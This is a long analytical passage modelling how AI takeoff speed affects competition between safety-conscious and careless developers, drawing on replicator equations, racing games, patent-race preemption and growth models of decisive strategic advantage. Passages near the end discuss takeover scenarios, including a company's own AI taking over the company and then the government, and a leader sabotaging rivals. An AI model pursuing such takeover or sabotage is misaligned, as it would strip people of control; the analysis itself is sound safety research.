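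The four-year figure depends on the invented costs, so it isn't evidence about real takeoffs. Cutting the delay to one month, for example, moves the best takeoff length to about two and a half years. But whenever a developer bears both a calendar cost and a delay, some intermediate length leaves it with a larger market share than a very short or very long takeoff would. This is a numerical version of Kokotajlo's hope for "a moderate date competition".

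### How long until a practice disappears

An exponential decline never reaches zero, so the formulas above don't give a date by which competition has eliminated safe developers. Population geneticists handle the same problem by calculating a beneficial mutation's time to fixation, which is how long it takes to spread from one individual in a population of N to all but one.

The answer follows from the odds. They start at about 1/N and finish at about N, so they have to grow by a factor of N². If the mutation has an advantage of s per generation, the logarithm of the odds rises by s each time, and fixation takes about

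(2/s) ln N generations.

Stephan (2025), in *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint*, gives an example in which fixation takes 198 generations in a population of 20,000 with an advantage of 0.1.

Population size has little effect on the time. With 100 companies in place of 20,000 organisms, the formula gives 92 generations, so a population 200 times smaller only roughly halves the time. Doubling the advantage s also halves it. Roberts and Josephs (2026) point out in *Summary statistics and approximate bayesian computation are comparable to convolutional neural networks* that the result is most sensitive to s because s is outside the logarithm. They add that the relationship breaks down when, among other things, the population changes in size.

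They also note that chance eliminates most beneficial mutations while they are still rare. A single company that skips safety tests could likewise fail because of a lawsuit or a bad product, even if skipping them gave it an advantage. And a practice that does spread may look unimportant for a long time. Using figures for fruit flies, Stephan estimates that a beneficial mutation has a frequency of 10 percent or less for about 35 percent of the time it takes to spread through the whole population.

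In AI, though, the careless developer may already have half the market. With an advantage of 0.1 per generation, it would take 46 generations to push the safe developer's share from 50 percent to 1 percent. The time this takes depends on what counts as a generation.

One candidate for the length of a generation is the time between leading models. The research group Epoch AI combines test results into an index of capability. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and OpenAI's o1 led it for a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader has held first place for about seven weeks. At seven weeks each, 46 generations take a little over six years. But this measures the time until a better model appears, from the same company or another, and a single developer may take much longer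 between its own major models.

If a generation is instead a yearly budget, in which managers decide again how much to spend on safety, the process takes 46 years. With ten-minute generations of AI systems, it takes less than eight hours but doesn't select among companies.

None of these is obviously the right choice. As AI speeds up, intervals between models can shrink along with AI's doubling time, as in Case 1, but budget years can't, as in Case 2.

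The formula also gives the advantage a rival would need to cut the safe developer's market share from 50 percent to 1 percent during a six-month takeoff. Six months contains fewer than four seven-week generations, so the rival's growth factor would have to be about 3.4 times the safe developer's in each one. A 10 percent safety cost gives the rival far less than that, but a three-month delay might be enough if capability doubled about every two weeks.

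### The strategy-stealing assumption

If the two developers grow at the same rate, a − b is zero and the odds never change. A safe developer that starts takeoff with 30 percent of the market still has 30 percent at the end, whether takeoff lasts three weeks or thirty years.

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) describes a condition under which this would happen. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win them "a similar amount of flexible influence". Flexible influence means resources, such as money and computing power, that their owners can use later for whatever they turn out to want. The name comes from a proof in game theory that the second player in some games can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make a harmless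 extra move and then use that strategy.

For AI developers, the assumption means the safe developer can copy whatever makes its rival grow. If the rival's AI earns money by trading and spends it on chips, the safe developer's AI can do the same and keep the proceeds under human control. The assumption can fail if there is an alignment tax, because the safe developer then can't use the strategy as well as its rival.

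In a comment on the post, Wei Dai argued that such failures are more than a percentage cost, because obeying people is fundamentally in tension with keeping up with AI systems that don't. He said that an AI that respects its user's wishes must also respect the user's mistakes, including failing to understand a complicated strategy well enough to approve it. Christiano replied that he was imagining an AI whose user could ask it to acquire influence and make sure the user stays in control of it, rather than one that waits for narrow instructions such as starting a car company. Dai answered that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower requests, and suspected him of using narrow requests to argue for safety and broad ones to argue for competitiveness. Christiano said that the narrow requests belonged to a step in training, not to the AI that people would finally use.

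In the same exchange, Christiano accepted that unaligned systems might care more about the distant future than people do and so invest more in it. He considered this a one-time advantage that leaves the basic dynamics unchanged. In the model, such an advantage lowers the safe developer's odds once, as a single delay does, but not its growth rate. Dai objected that a one-time loss could still be most of what matters. Case 3 supports his objection, since one delay with monthly doubling lowers the safe developer's odds more than a 10 percent handicap does over thousandfold growth.

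Christiano explained that he offered the assumption for the sake of argument. Dai considered it unjustified as a default. The assumption is easier to check for companies than for superhuman AI, because the test is whether a safe developer grows as fast as rivals with the same resources.

### What the model leaves out

Imitation is probably the most important thing the equations leave out. They assume that a leader's advantage keeps compounding and that nobody learns from anyone else. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best freely available models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. If any developer can match the leaders of a year ago by starting from such a model, it can never fall more than a year behind. With capability doubling every four months, the safe share then can't fall below 11 percent. With monthly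 doubling, the minimum is about one part in 4,000, so imitation protects safe developers much less in a fast takeoff unless it speeds up too.

Companies can also copy each other's safety practices or drop their own. In the equations, a safe developer can shrink but cannot drop its safety practices. If all safe developers dropped theirs because they expected to lose market share, the safe share could fall to zero on the first day, without any difference in growth.

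Developers also need a minimum size. If a company can't afford to train its next model with less than 15 percent of the market, it loses share gradually until it falls below that level, then exits. In Case 2 that happens after about 17 years. In Case 3 the company survives its three-month delay if capability doubles every two months, but not if it doubles monthly.

Unequal starting shares change only the starting odds. *Investigating the Consequences of Interference between Multiple CD8+ T Cell Escape Mutations*, a paper on how HIV evades the immune system, gives the time for a growing type to reach half of the population as the logarithm of the starting odds against it, divided by its advantage. A safe developer with 80 percent of the market has odds of 4 in its favor, so in Case 2 its rival needs about 14 years to reach an equal share. With monthly doubling, a three-month delay would still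 reduce the safe developer's share to a third.

With only a handful of developers, luck also matters more than replicator equations predict. One failed training run could affect a developer's market share more than years of a 10 percent safety cost. Han (2023) notes in *Evolutionary game theory* that replicator equations assume very large populations and that smaller ones require methods that include chance.

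If customers value safety enough to make the alignment tax negative, a − b is positive and the safe developer gains share. More likely, only some customers care. If they make up a fifth of the market and refuse to buy from anyone else, the safe developer's share falls toward 20 percent and stays there. Its disadvantage would then depend on its current share, a pattern biologists call frequency dependence. Someone who extrapolated from its growth rate when it still had half the market would wrongly predict that it would disappear.

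## Game theory of short and long races

In the growth equations, a safe developer can lose market share but can't decide to change its approach to safety. Game theory adds that decision by working out what each developer would do if it took its rivals' likely choices into account. It can therefore represent a manager who anticipates rivals' moves and cuts safety work before losing any customers.

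### One race and no second round

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The model has one race and one winner, so no team loses customers or releases a second product. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its probability of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

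Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and µ, so when µ is large, ability affects the result more than skipping precautions does. For example, if full precautions take three months and differences in ability can put one team up to six months ahead of another, µ is 2.

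Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth s × e, the difference between succeeding itself and watching a rival succeed. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

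(ε/µ) × s × e = ε/n, which gives s = µ/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader wins, but it can't take so many precautions that the second team would gain by taking fewer and overtaking it. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e. A leader one month ahead can complete one of the three months of precautions when e is 1, and two when e is 0.5, because at the lower value the second team would rather let a fairly safe rival win than win recklessly.

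For µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams skip precautions, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Information can also increase the danger. Two teams that know nothing about either team's capability take full precautions, while two that know exactly how their capabilities compare have a 42 percent chance of disaster.

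This model has no earlier round in which a team could have lost anything by being safe. Teams skip precautions only because they expect to lose if they take them.

The length of the takeoff doesn't appear in the formulas either. The risk depends on how far apart the teams are compared with the time that precautions take. If differences in ability can be worth a year instead of six months, the 42 percent falls to 23 percent. But takeoff speed could matter through e. A team has reason to treat second place as a disaster if it expects the winner of a fast takeoff to dominate everyone permanently, but it may not mind second place much if it expects a slow takeoff with room for several companies. That would make a fast takeoff more dangerous, in line with the harm argument.

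A short race might help by limiting how far teams cut safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach the equilibrium gradually, through small safety cuts made in response to each other. They call this a "ratchet effect" and expect it if the race takes some time, though they calculate only the end point, not the steps. If managers only react to cuts that rivals have already made, a short race could finish before safety has fallen far. But managers who foresee the equilibrium may go there at once, and the ratchet could also run for years before takeoff begins.

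### When a small lead makes the follower quit

The teams in that model choose once. In a longer race, a company that falls behind can speed up or quit. Economists have studied this decision in patent races, where the first company to make a discovery gets most of the reward. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues asked how large a lead makes the follower give up, and found that one day is enough in their simplest model.

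That model has two equally good firms, one of which starts slightly earlier. The longer a firm has done research, the better its chance of making the discovery at any given moment. One firm alone would expect a profit, but if both kept going until the discovery, both would expect a loss.

In what economists call preemption, the follower quits immediately, even though its chances of winning may be almost as good as the leader's. The leader will be the first to gain enough experience that continuing pays even against a rival that never gives up. From then on the leader is certain to stay, and the follower, which still expects a loss, will have to leave. The follower can foresee this, so it has no reason to spend money in the meantime.

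Preemption would be harsher for a safe developer than anything in the growth equations. A developer that delays by three months loses some market share in those equations, but under preemption it could quit on the first day, before either company has anything to sell. However, preemption favors whoever is ahead, so a safe developer with a small lead would drive out a careless rival just as quickly.

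Preemption depends on the follower being unable to overtake, or "leapfrog", the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways the follower might do so.

A breakthrough can let the follower overtake the leader. Suppose the firms have to make a preliminary invention before they can work on the final one. If the follower is lucky and makes the preliminary invention first, the former leader may quit instead. Depending on the costs and the odds, the follower either gives up at the start, competes until a certain date, or stays in unless the leader makes the preliminary invention early.

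The other is secrecy, modeled as a one-period delay before each firm learns what its rival has done. In each period a firm can stop, advance one step, or advance two steps at more than twice the cost. A follower that is two or more steps behind quits, and the leader then continues one step at a time. Firms that are level both advance two steps, provided that the finish isn't too far away. If the gap is one step, either firm would be worse off if its rival could predict its move, so the follower randomizes between quitting and advancing two steps, and the leader randomizes between advancing one step and two.

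For example, suppose the prize is worth 100, one step costs 4 and two steps cost 9. The leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two. The equations give a 90 percent chance that the follower quits, but the leader still hurries 82 percent of the time in case it doesn't. With a lead of two steps, the leader would never need to hurry. A company that can safely slow down in the race can presumably also take time to test, though a slower pace isn't itself safety work.

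As the information delay shrinks, so does the gap at which the follower quits, until any lead is again enough to make it quit. A follower in this model keeps competing only if the time by which it trails is no longer than the information delay. A safe developer that finishes three months late could therefore stay in the race if rivals take at least three months to learn of each other's progress. This holds at any speed of AI progress. If AI improves ten times faster, three months of testing puts the safe developer ten times as many steps behind, but rivals also take ten times as many steps before anyone finds out.

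In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) studied preemption games in which each firm's progress is secret and changes over time.

The top model on Epoch AI's index changes often, which suggests that leapfrogging is common in AI, although a company sometimes replaces its own model. A developer that is behind today therefore has some reason to keep going. Preemption also requires that two companies racing to the end would both lose money, but investors may expect the AI market to be large enough for several. In Fudenberg and colleagues' secrecy model, a larger prize makes firms that are level or one step behind keep competing even when the finish is further away. These reasons to keep competing are weakest in a very fast takeoff with one winner, where a developer that falls behind may not get another release to catch up.

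### Short and long races compared

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, vary the length of the race directly. Teams develop AI in rounds, and in each round a team can follow safety precautions or ignore them. The model has seven quantities:

- W is the number of rounds a safe team needs to finish.
- B is the prize for finishing first, which teams share if they tie.
- b is the income that the teams' products bring in each round before the finish. The teams divide it in proportion to their speed.
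- c is what a safe team pays for its precautions each round.
- s is the speed of an unsafe team, compared with 1 for a safe team. An unsafe team finishes in W/s rounds.
- p_r is the probability that a team that always ignores safety suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned.
- p_fo is the probability, in each round, that an unsafe team gets caught and earns nothing from its products in that round.

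Some teams are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are conditionally safe, which means they begin safely and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

Suppose b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, B = 10,000, p_r = 0.6 and p_fo = 0.5. Leaving the prize aside, two safe teams each receive 2 per round and lose 1 to precautions, so they each net 1. A safe team facing an unsafe one receives all 4 if its rival is caught and 1.6 if not, so it averages 1.8 after precautions.

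If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize matters much more than this income. Two safe teams share it, which is worth 50 per round to each, so each earns 51. An unsafe team beats a safe one to the whole prize. It also finishes in 67 rounds, so the prize is worth 150 per round. Adding 1.2 for its products and multiplying by its 40 percent chance of avoiding disaster gives 60.5. The average earnings per round are:

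| Team | Rival | W = 100 | W = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 51 | 1.005 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 60.5 | 0.49 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 30.6 | 0.60 |

In the short race, a team earns more by ignoring safety, whatever its rival does. Yet two unsafe teams earn 30.6 each, while two safe teams would earn 51 each. In the race of a million rounds, the prize is worth almost nothing per round, and a safe team earns more than an unsafe one against either kind of rival.

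For short races in general, the income from products is small enough to ignore. Two safe teams then do better than two unsafe ones if

B/2W > (1 − p_r) × sB/2W, or p_r > 1 − 1/s.

To find out which strategy spreads, Han and colleagues compare what the two earn in a population split evenly between them. A safe team gets half the prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe team and half against an unsafe one, and gets it s times as fast. Safety therefore spreads if

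B/2W > (1 − p_r) × 3sB/2W, or p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s at 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where the teams would all be better off if all were safe, but unsafe conduct spreads. The example's 60 percent risk is well inside this zone. With five teams in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent, because one unsafe team is enough to take the prize from four safe ones.

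"Better off" refers only to the teams' own earnings. In another version, a disaster also reduces the other teams' earnings, but the short-race thresholds stay the same because a safe team facing an unsafe one already earns almost nothing. The model excludes harm to anyone outside the race. If a disaster could kill those people, society should prefer safety at risks far below 33 percent.

### What makes long races safer

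A long race doesn't always favor safety. In the example, unsafe teams have a 50 percent chance of getting caught in each round. Without that chance, teams that are always safe would spread in a long race only at a risk above 64 percent, so they would lose at a risk of 60 percent. Conditionally safe teams would still do well at any risk above 25 percent, because they lose a little in the first round and then stop letting their rival take advantage of them. This doesn't help in a short race, because the unsafe team is already a round ahead when they respond, and it takes the prize.

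Detection can even make teams too careful by Han and colleagues' measure. If unsafe teams have a 50 percent chance of getting caught, safety spreads in a long race even when the risk of disaster is zero, although teams would earn more by ignoring safety whenever that risk is below 33 percent. The paper therefore recommends encouraging risk-taking in some long races, but this recommendation depends on counting only the teams' earnings.

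In this model, a race counts as "short" if the prize, spread over the rounds, is much larger than the ordinary income per round. Such a race isn't necessarily short in months, because the model doesn't assume how long winning takes, as Han explains in his later overview. In the example, the switch from unsafe to safe comes at about 2,300 rounds, but with a prize ten times larger it would come at about 23,000.

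A faster takeoff doesn't automatically make the race short, since the same number of rounds may take less time. But it could change the income from each round. Suppose a race takes 10,000 rounds, which favors safety in the example. Now suppose AI speeds up research tenfold while customers keep paying the same amount per month. Each round then brings in a tenth as much, and if the cost of precautions per round falls in the same proportion, the race favors unsafe teams. This supports the harm argument, because ordinary customers give developers a reason to be careful about getting caught, and a fast takeoff makes those customers less important compared with the prize.

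### Expectations when there is only one race

Han and colleagues use average earnings per round, which rewards an unsafe team for finishing early. That makes sense if the team can start another race straight away. If a takeoff happens only once, total earnings seem a better measure, and using them considerably changes the incentives in the short race. Two safe teams would earn 5,100 each over 100 rounds. An unsafe team facing a safe one would expect to earn about 4,030, so a team that knows its rival will be safe does better by being safe too.

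Against an unsafe rival, however, a safe team would earn only 120, compared with 2,040 if it ignored safety too. With these numbers, each team should be safe only if it is at least 64 percent confident that its rival will be. A company could therefore abandon its precautions without wanting to exploit anyone, just because it doesn't trust the other company to keep its own.

### How much time selection gets in the model

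In the model, the length of a race doesn't limit the time available for selection, so the result for short races isn't evidence that competition can eliminate safe developers quickly.

Han and colleagues model a population of 100 teams. Each team compares its earnings with another's, and the more the other team earns, the more likely the first is to copy its strategy. Occasionally a team tries a different strategy at random. The researchers then calculate the share of time the population spends with each strategy in the long run. Teams can therefore repeat the 100-round race and compare results as often as necessary, but in a real takeoff they may run it only once.

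The copying rule allows a rough estimate of how many comparisons each team must make before nearly all teams are of one type. The estimate assumes that half the teams start out safe and half unsafe, and it leaves out luck and conditionally safe teams. At the copying strength Han and colleagues use for most of their main results, each team would have to make five or six comparisons before 99 percent of teams in the short race were unsafe. In the million-round race, each team would have to make about 150 comparisons before 99 percent were safe, because the difference in earnings is so small.

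Even five or six comparisons are too many if each requires a finished race and there is only one takeoff. If developers learn only by copying others that have already done better, a fast takeoff would protect safe developers from this kind of selection. But a manager who can work out the earnings in advance doesn't have to wait for anyone to finish. The model gives the direction of the incentives, but how quickly developers respond depends on whether they copy past winners or work out the earnings ahead of time.

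### Punishments, rewards and agreements

Two later papers study ways out of the dilemma zone, but only for short races. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), safe teams can slow unsafe rivals, for instance by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to work with them. They can also speed up other safe teams by sharing staff or knowledge. Either action also slows the team that takes it.

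Punishment can work in the dilemma zone even if it slows the punisher as much as the rival. In the extreme case, both teams stop, so the unsafe team never reaches the prize that made ignoring safety worthwhile. But if the risk of disaster is low, punishment that slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little also stops teams from taking risks that would have left them all better off. Rewards avoid this problem. If a reward speeds up another safe team by 3 and slows the giver by 1.5, with s still at 1.5, the risk above which rewarding teams can spread against unsafe ones falls from 78 to 44 percent. However, safe teams that accept rewards without giving any do better than the teams that give them, so the givers remain rare. Han and colleagues consider rewards the better choice when nobody knows how high the risk is, and punishment stronger when the risk is clearly high.

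*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two teams can agree in advance to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it, and only a team that breaks it is punished. A team that refuses can ignore safety without punishment, but teams willing to sign then ignore safety against it too, so refusing doesn't give it an easy win.

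In the dilemma zone, such agreements produce more safe conduct than punishment alone, especially when punishment isn't very efficient. When risk is low, they leave teams free to take chances. Han (2022) compares these results with those for unconditional punishment and for no incentives in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*. The agreements work about as well if an outside institution does the punishing. But if a team must give up too much to punish a rival, some teams sign and then cheat.

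A takeoff with few rounds would weaken these remedies. A team punishes its rival only after seeing what the rival did in the previous round. This delay matters little in a race of 100 rounds, because most of the race is still to come. If the takeoff consists of two or three major decisions, a cheater may win before anyone can slow it down.

An agreement might still help if companies make it before takeoff and have good reason to believe each other. Under the totals for a single race, a team needs to be only 64 percent confident that its rival will choose safety to prefer safety itself. Inspections or a record of kept promises could provide that confidence even if there were no time to punish a company that broke its word.

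## Growth models: when a small lead widens and when it closes

The argument that a fast takeoff harms safe developers holds only if a lead of a few months is enough for one developer to dominate the rest. In 2019, Kokotajlo tried to estimate how large a lead would be necessary. He later found a mistake in his reasoning, and correcting it removes much of the advantage he had attributed to the leader.

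### From thirty years to three

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Paul Christiano's forecast that AI will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In such a "soft" takeoff, progress is continuous and many projects contribute to it. Kokotajlo still saw at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world.

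He argues from military history that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes could shoot down planes thirty years older, limited only by their ammunition. No country ever got thirty years ahead of its contemporaries, so none conquered the world. But if progress is 10 to 100 times faster, thirty years of it takes between three years and about four months, and technology projects do sometimes get that far ahead.

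In Kokotajlo's model, a project can widen its lead without inventing more than everyone else combined. Each project can use all public inventions plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets has the most to work with and pulls away from the second. He expected projects to keep their secrets, because leaks and spying depend on people and wouldn't become 10 to 100 times faster. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its atomic bomb four years after the United States did. He also expected investors to be patient, since DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year and its parent company kept funding it.

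In his example, a project starts a year ahead and its lead shrinks to six months. He compares those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, so the comparison holds only if progress has sped up by another factor of three.

Commenters objected to the assumption about money, because a project that keeps its inventions secret can't sell them and so has less to spend on chips than rivals that sell theirs. If AI causes an economic boom, backers who could afford the leading project one year might not be able to afford it two years later. Kokotajlo answered that a government could tax the boom to pay for a secret project. A project could also sell its service while keeping the method secret, as Google does with its search engine.

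### Leads in ideas and leads in time

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo identified a different mistake. He had confused the number of ideas only the leader has with the time others need to catch up. If the leader has 100 secret ideas and everyone discovers 100 a year, the leader is a year ahead. If everyone starts discovering 1,000 a year, the same 100 ideas give a lead of about five weeks, and the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

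He compares two projects that share nothing to identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

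A safe developer gets this help only if it is behind in ideas. If each test takes three months no matter how fast AI is improving, every test puts the developer three months behind again.

Kokotajlo concluded that his corrected argument pointed to nearly the opposite of what he had written, at least for a takeoff with many contributors. He still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano accepted that a major country might do so, but not that a company might. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company that took over the government through lobbying and activism, probably after its own AI had taken over the company, rather than a company at war with the United States.

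One commenter asked whether the ability to dominate depends on a lead in ideas rather than time. Kokotajlo said it might, and called his model "a bit janky". If the two cars fought, a 100-meter lead could matter more than a three-second lead. Calculating how far ahead three months puts a developer requires an equation for how capability grows.

### What three months is worth

Suppose the follower's capability grows along the same curve as the leader's, three months later. If growth is exponential, the leader's capability is always the same multiple of the follower's, about 1.7 when capability doubles every four months.

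Growth can also accelerate, because more capable AI does more of the research. The simplest equation for this is

dx/dt = ax².

Dividing by x² gives d(1/x)/dt = −a, so 1/x falls at a steady rate and reaches zero on a definite date. With m months left until that date,

leader = 1/(am) and follower = 1/(a(m + 3)).

The ratio between them is (m + 3)/m, or 1 + 3/m.

| Time until the leader's curve diverges | Leader's capability divided by the follower's |
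|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.25 |
| 3 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 4 |
| 1 week | 14 |

The follower is a slightly worse competitor for most of that year, but it becomes irrelevant in the last month, even though it is still exactly three months behind.

Under this equation, a proportional cut in growth also does far more damage. Suppose two developers start level, but the safe one gives up a tenth of its growth rate at any given level of capability, so that dx/dt = 0.9ax². When its rival has grown a thousandfold, the safe developer has grown only tenfold. If market share is proportional to capability, the safe developer has 1 percent of the market, compared with a third under exponential growth with the same handicap. The gap is larger here because falling behind also lowers a developer's percentage growth rate, which puts it further behind.

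In this model each doubling takes half as long as the one before. World output once grew in roughly this way. According to Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, each doubling from 1100 to 1913 was between two and three times as fast as the previous one. Since then the speedups have been smaller, and the doubling that ended in 2000 was slower than the one before it, taking 23 years instead of 15. For AI, Davidson's best guess is that a couple of doublings will each be three or four times as fast as the one before, after which the ratio will settle slightly below two.

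The equation must fail before the date when it predicts infinite capability, because nothing real grows to infinity. If capability can't exceed 100 times its level at the twelve-month mark, the leader hits this ceiling less than four days before the curve would have reached infinity. At that point the leader is 26 times as capable as the follower. It is 18 times as capable a month later and nine times as capable after two months, and the follower catches up after three.

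Raising the ceiling tenfold would increase the peak ratio from 26 to about 250, but the follower would still catch up three months after the leader reached the ceiling. A safe developer that fell behind would therefore lose permanently only if the leader did something irreversible during those three months.

Growth can also slow in percentage terms, because later discoveries are harder. If capability x grows at the rate dx/dt = a√x, it increases with the square of time. A leader that starts three months before its follower is then 1.8 times as capable as the follower one year after starting, 1.2 times after three years and 1.05 times after ten. The follower stays three months behind, but the delay matters less and less.

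### Copying has to speed up too

Imitation also limits a lead when growth is accelerating. If the follower can copy everything the leader has had for more than a month, the leader is about 5 times as capable as the follower one week before the curve diverges, instead of 14 times. But to hold the leader to twice its own capability, the follower's copying delay can be no longer than the time left before the curve diverges, which in this example is one week.

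A commenter on Kokotajlo's review doubted this would happen, since leaks and spying depend largely on social habits that don't speed up with technology. Kokotajlo agreed, and thought one actor was probably more likely to gain a decisive advantage this time than in earlier accelerations, but he wasn't sure the effect would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

Leaks might even become rarer once AI systems do the research. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a commenter pointed out that no human employees would know the secrets and no human spies could join the staff. The commenter thought even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or perhaps months, unless other countries attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

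Sharing can also speed up takeoff. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI systems that speed up AI research. In this model, improvements that pass between organizations can make the whole field's progress self-amplifying, even when no single organization's progress would be on its own. So the leaks that keep a safe developer close to its rivals may also help cause the acceleration that makes a three-month delay dangerous.

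### Making a temporary lead permanent

Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, applies the same accelerating equation to countries in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). AI that can do both mental and physical work would let a country invest its output in more labor, which produces more output. If every country grew this way without trading, the largest would eventually produce more than 99 percent of world output. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

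Trade changes the result because countries that trade with each other grow as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, the other three quarters would outgrow it. A country or bloc must therefore start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent of world output.

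By the same arithmetic, three safe developers with a quarter of the total each could outgrow a careless fourth if they pooled their research as completely as trading countries pool their output. Kokotajlo had already doubted that such coalitions would form easily, because he thought AI research depended on a few talented people talking face to face.

Copying is the objection Forethought takes most seriously. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance improved with computing power. American companies would also compete to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Blocking both the copying and the foreign sales would take a large, coordinated government effort. Forethought thinks a leading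 country could probably outgrow the world if it made that effort, but doesn't know whether it would.

Even then the lead could be temporary. A country with 90 percent of world output would stop growing when it reached the limits of technology, and the others would catch up. Forethought argues that the leader could first claim resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that took control of the rest would have an advantage that others could not remove by copying its technology. Even if it could claim only its proportional share, that would be enough to preserve its 90 percent of world output.

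Overtaking the rest of the world is harder for a company. In Forethought's example, a company gains a temporary monopoly on the most advanced AI and acquires $1 trillion of factories, machines and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the world within nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month. Forethought estimates a doubling about once a year soon after AGI, which would turn $1 trillion into only $1.7 trillion in nine months. According to a later addition to the article, the scenario is more plausible if AI has first become much more capable through better software. But if a safe developer were only three months behind, the company would have to double its capital about every ten days. It would probably do better to prevent the safe developer from catching up, for instance by buying up most of the chips, lobbying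 for favorable regulation or sabotaging its rivals.

Whether one developer gets that far ahead may depend on what drives the acceleration. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three cases: AI improves only software, it also improves chip technology, or it speeds up chip production as well, which they call a "full-stack" explosion. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, and a full-stack one to spread it across many countries and industries. A safe developer would therefore have most to fear from a software explosion, which needs no new factories and can happen inside one company.

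Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that such an explosion is possible without additional chips. They think evidence on how much research effort improves AI algorithms suggests that the feedback from AI improving AI could outpace the growing difficulty of new discoveries. They also find possible ways around two obstacles: the months it takes to train a new system and the computing power that experiments need.

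The limit on how far software can improve is very uncertain. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a related simulation, drew its range of possible limits from asking various people how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain. A critic said this range was too narrow, and the simulation's author agreed that the real uncertainty was "way bigger" and that really dramatic explosions deserved more probability.

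### Is AI research accelerating itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) determines which kind of growth applies by how much faster researchers find improvements when existing algorithms are 1 percent better, with staff and computing power held fixed. If they find improvements more than 1 percent faster, the growth rate rises by itself. If it is exactly 1 percent, growth is exponential, and if it is less, the growth rate falls. The equation dx/dt = ax² corresponds to 2 percent, and the version with a square root to half a percent.

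In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, the figure is well below 1 percent. AI could raise it because better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find the next improvement. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of this loop with Epoch AI's capability index. They calculate that raising a model's score by one point takes roughly 15 percent better algorithms. Over the long run, algorithms have improved about as fast as research effort has grown, with both tripling each year. So the loop sustains itself if one more point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

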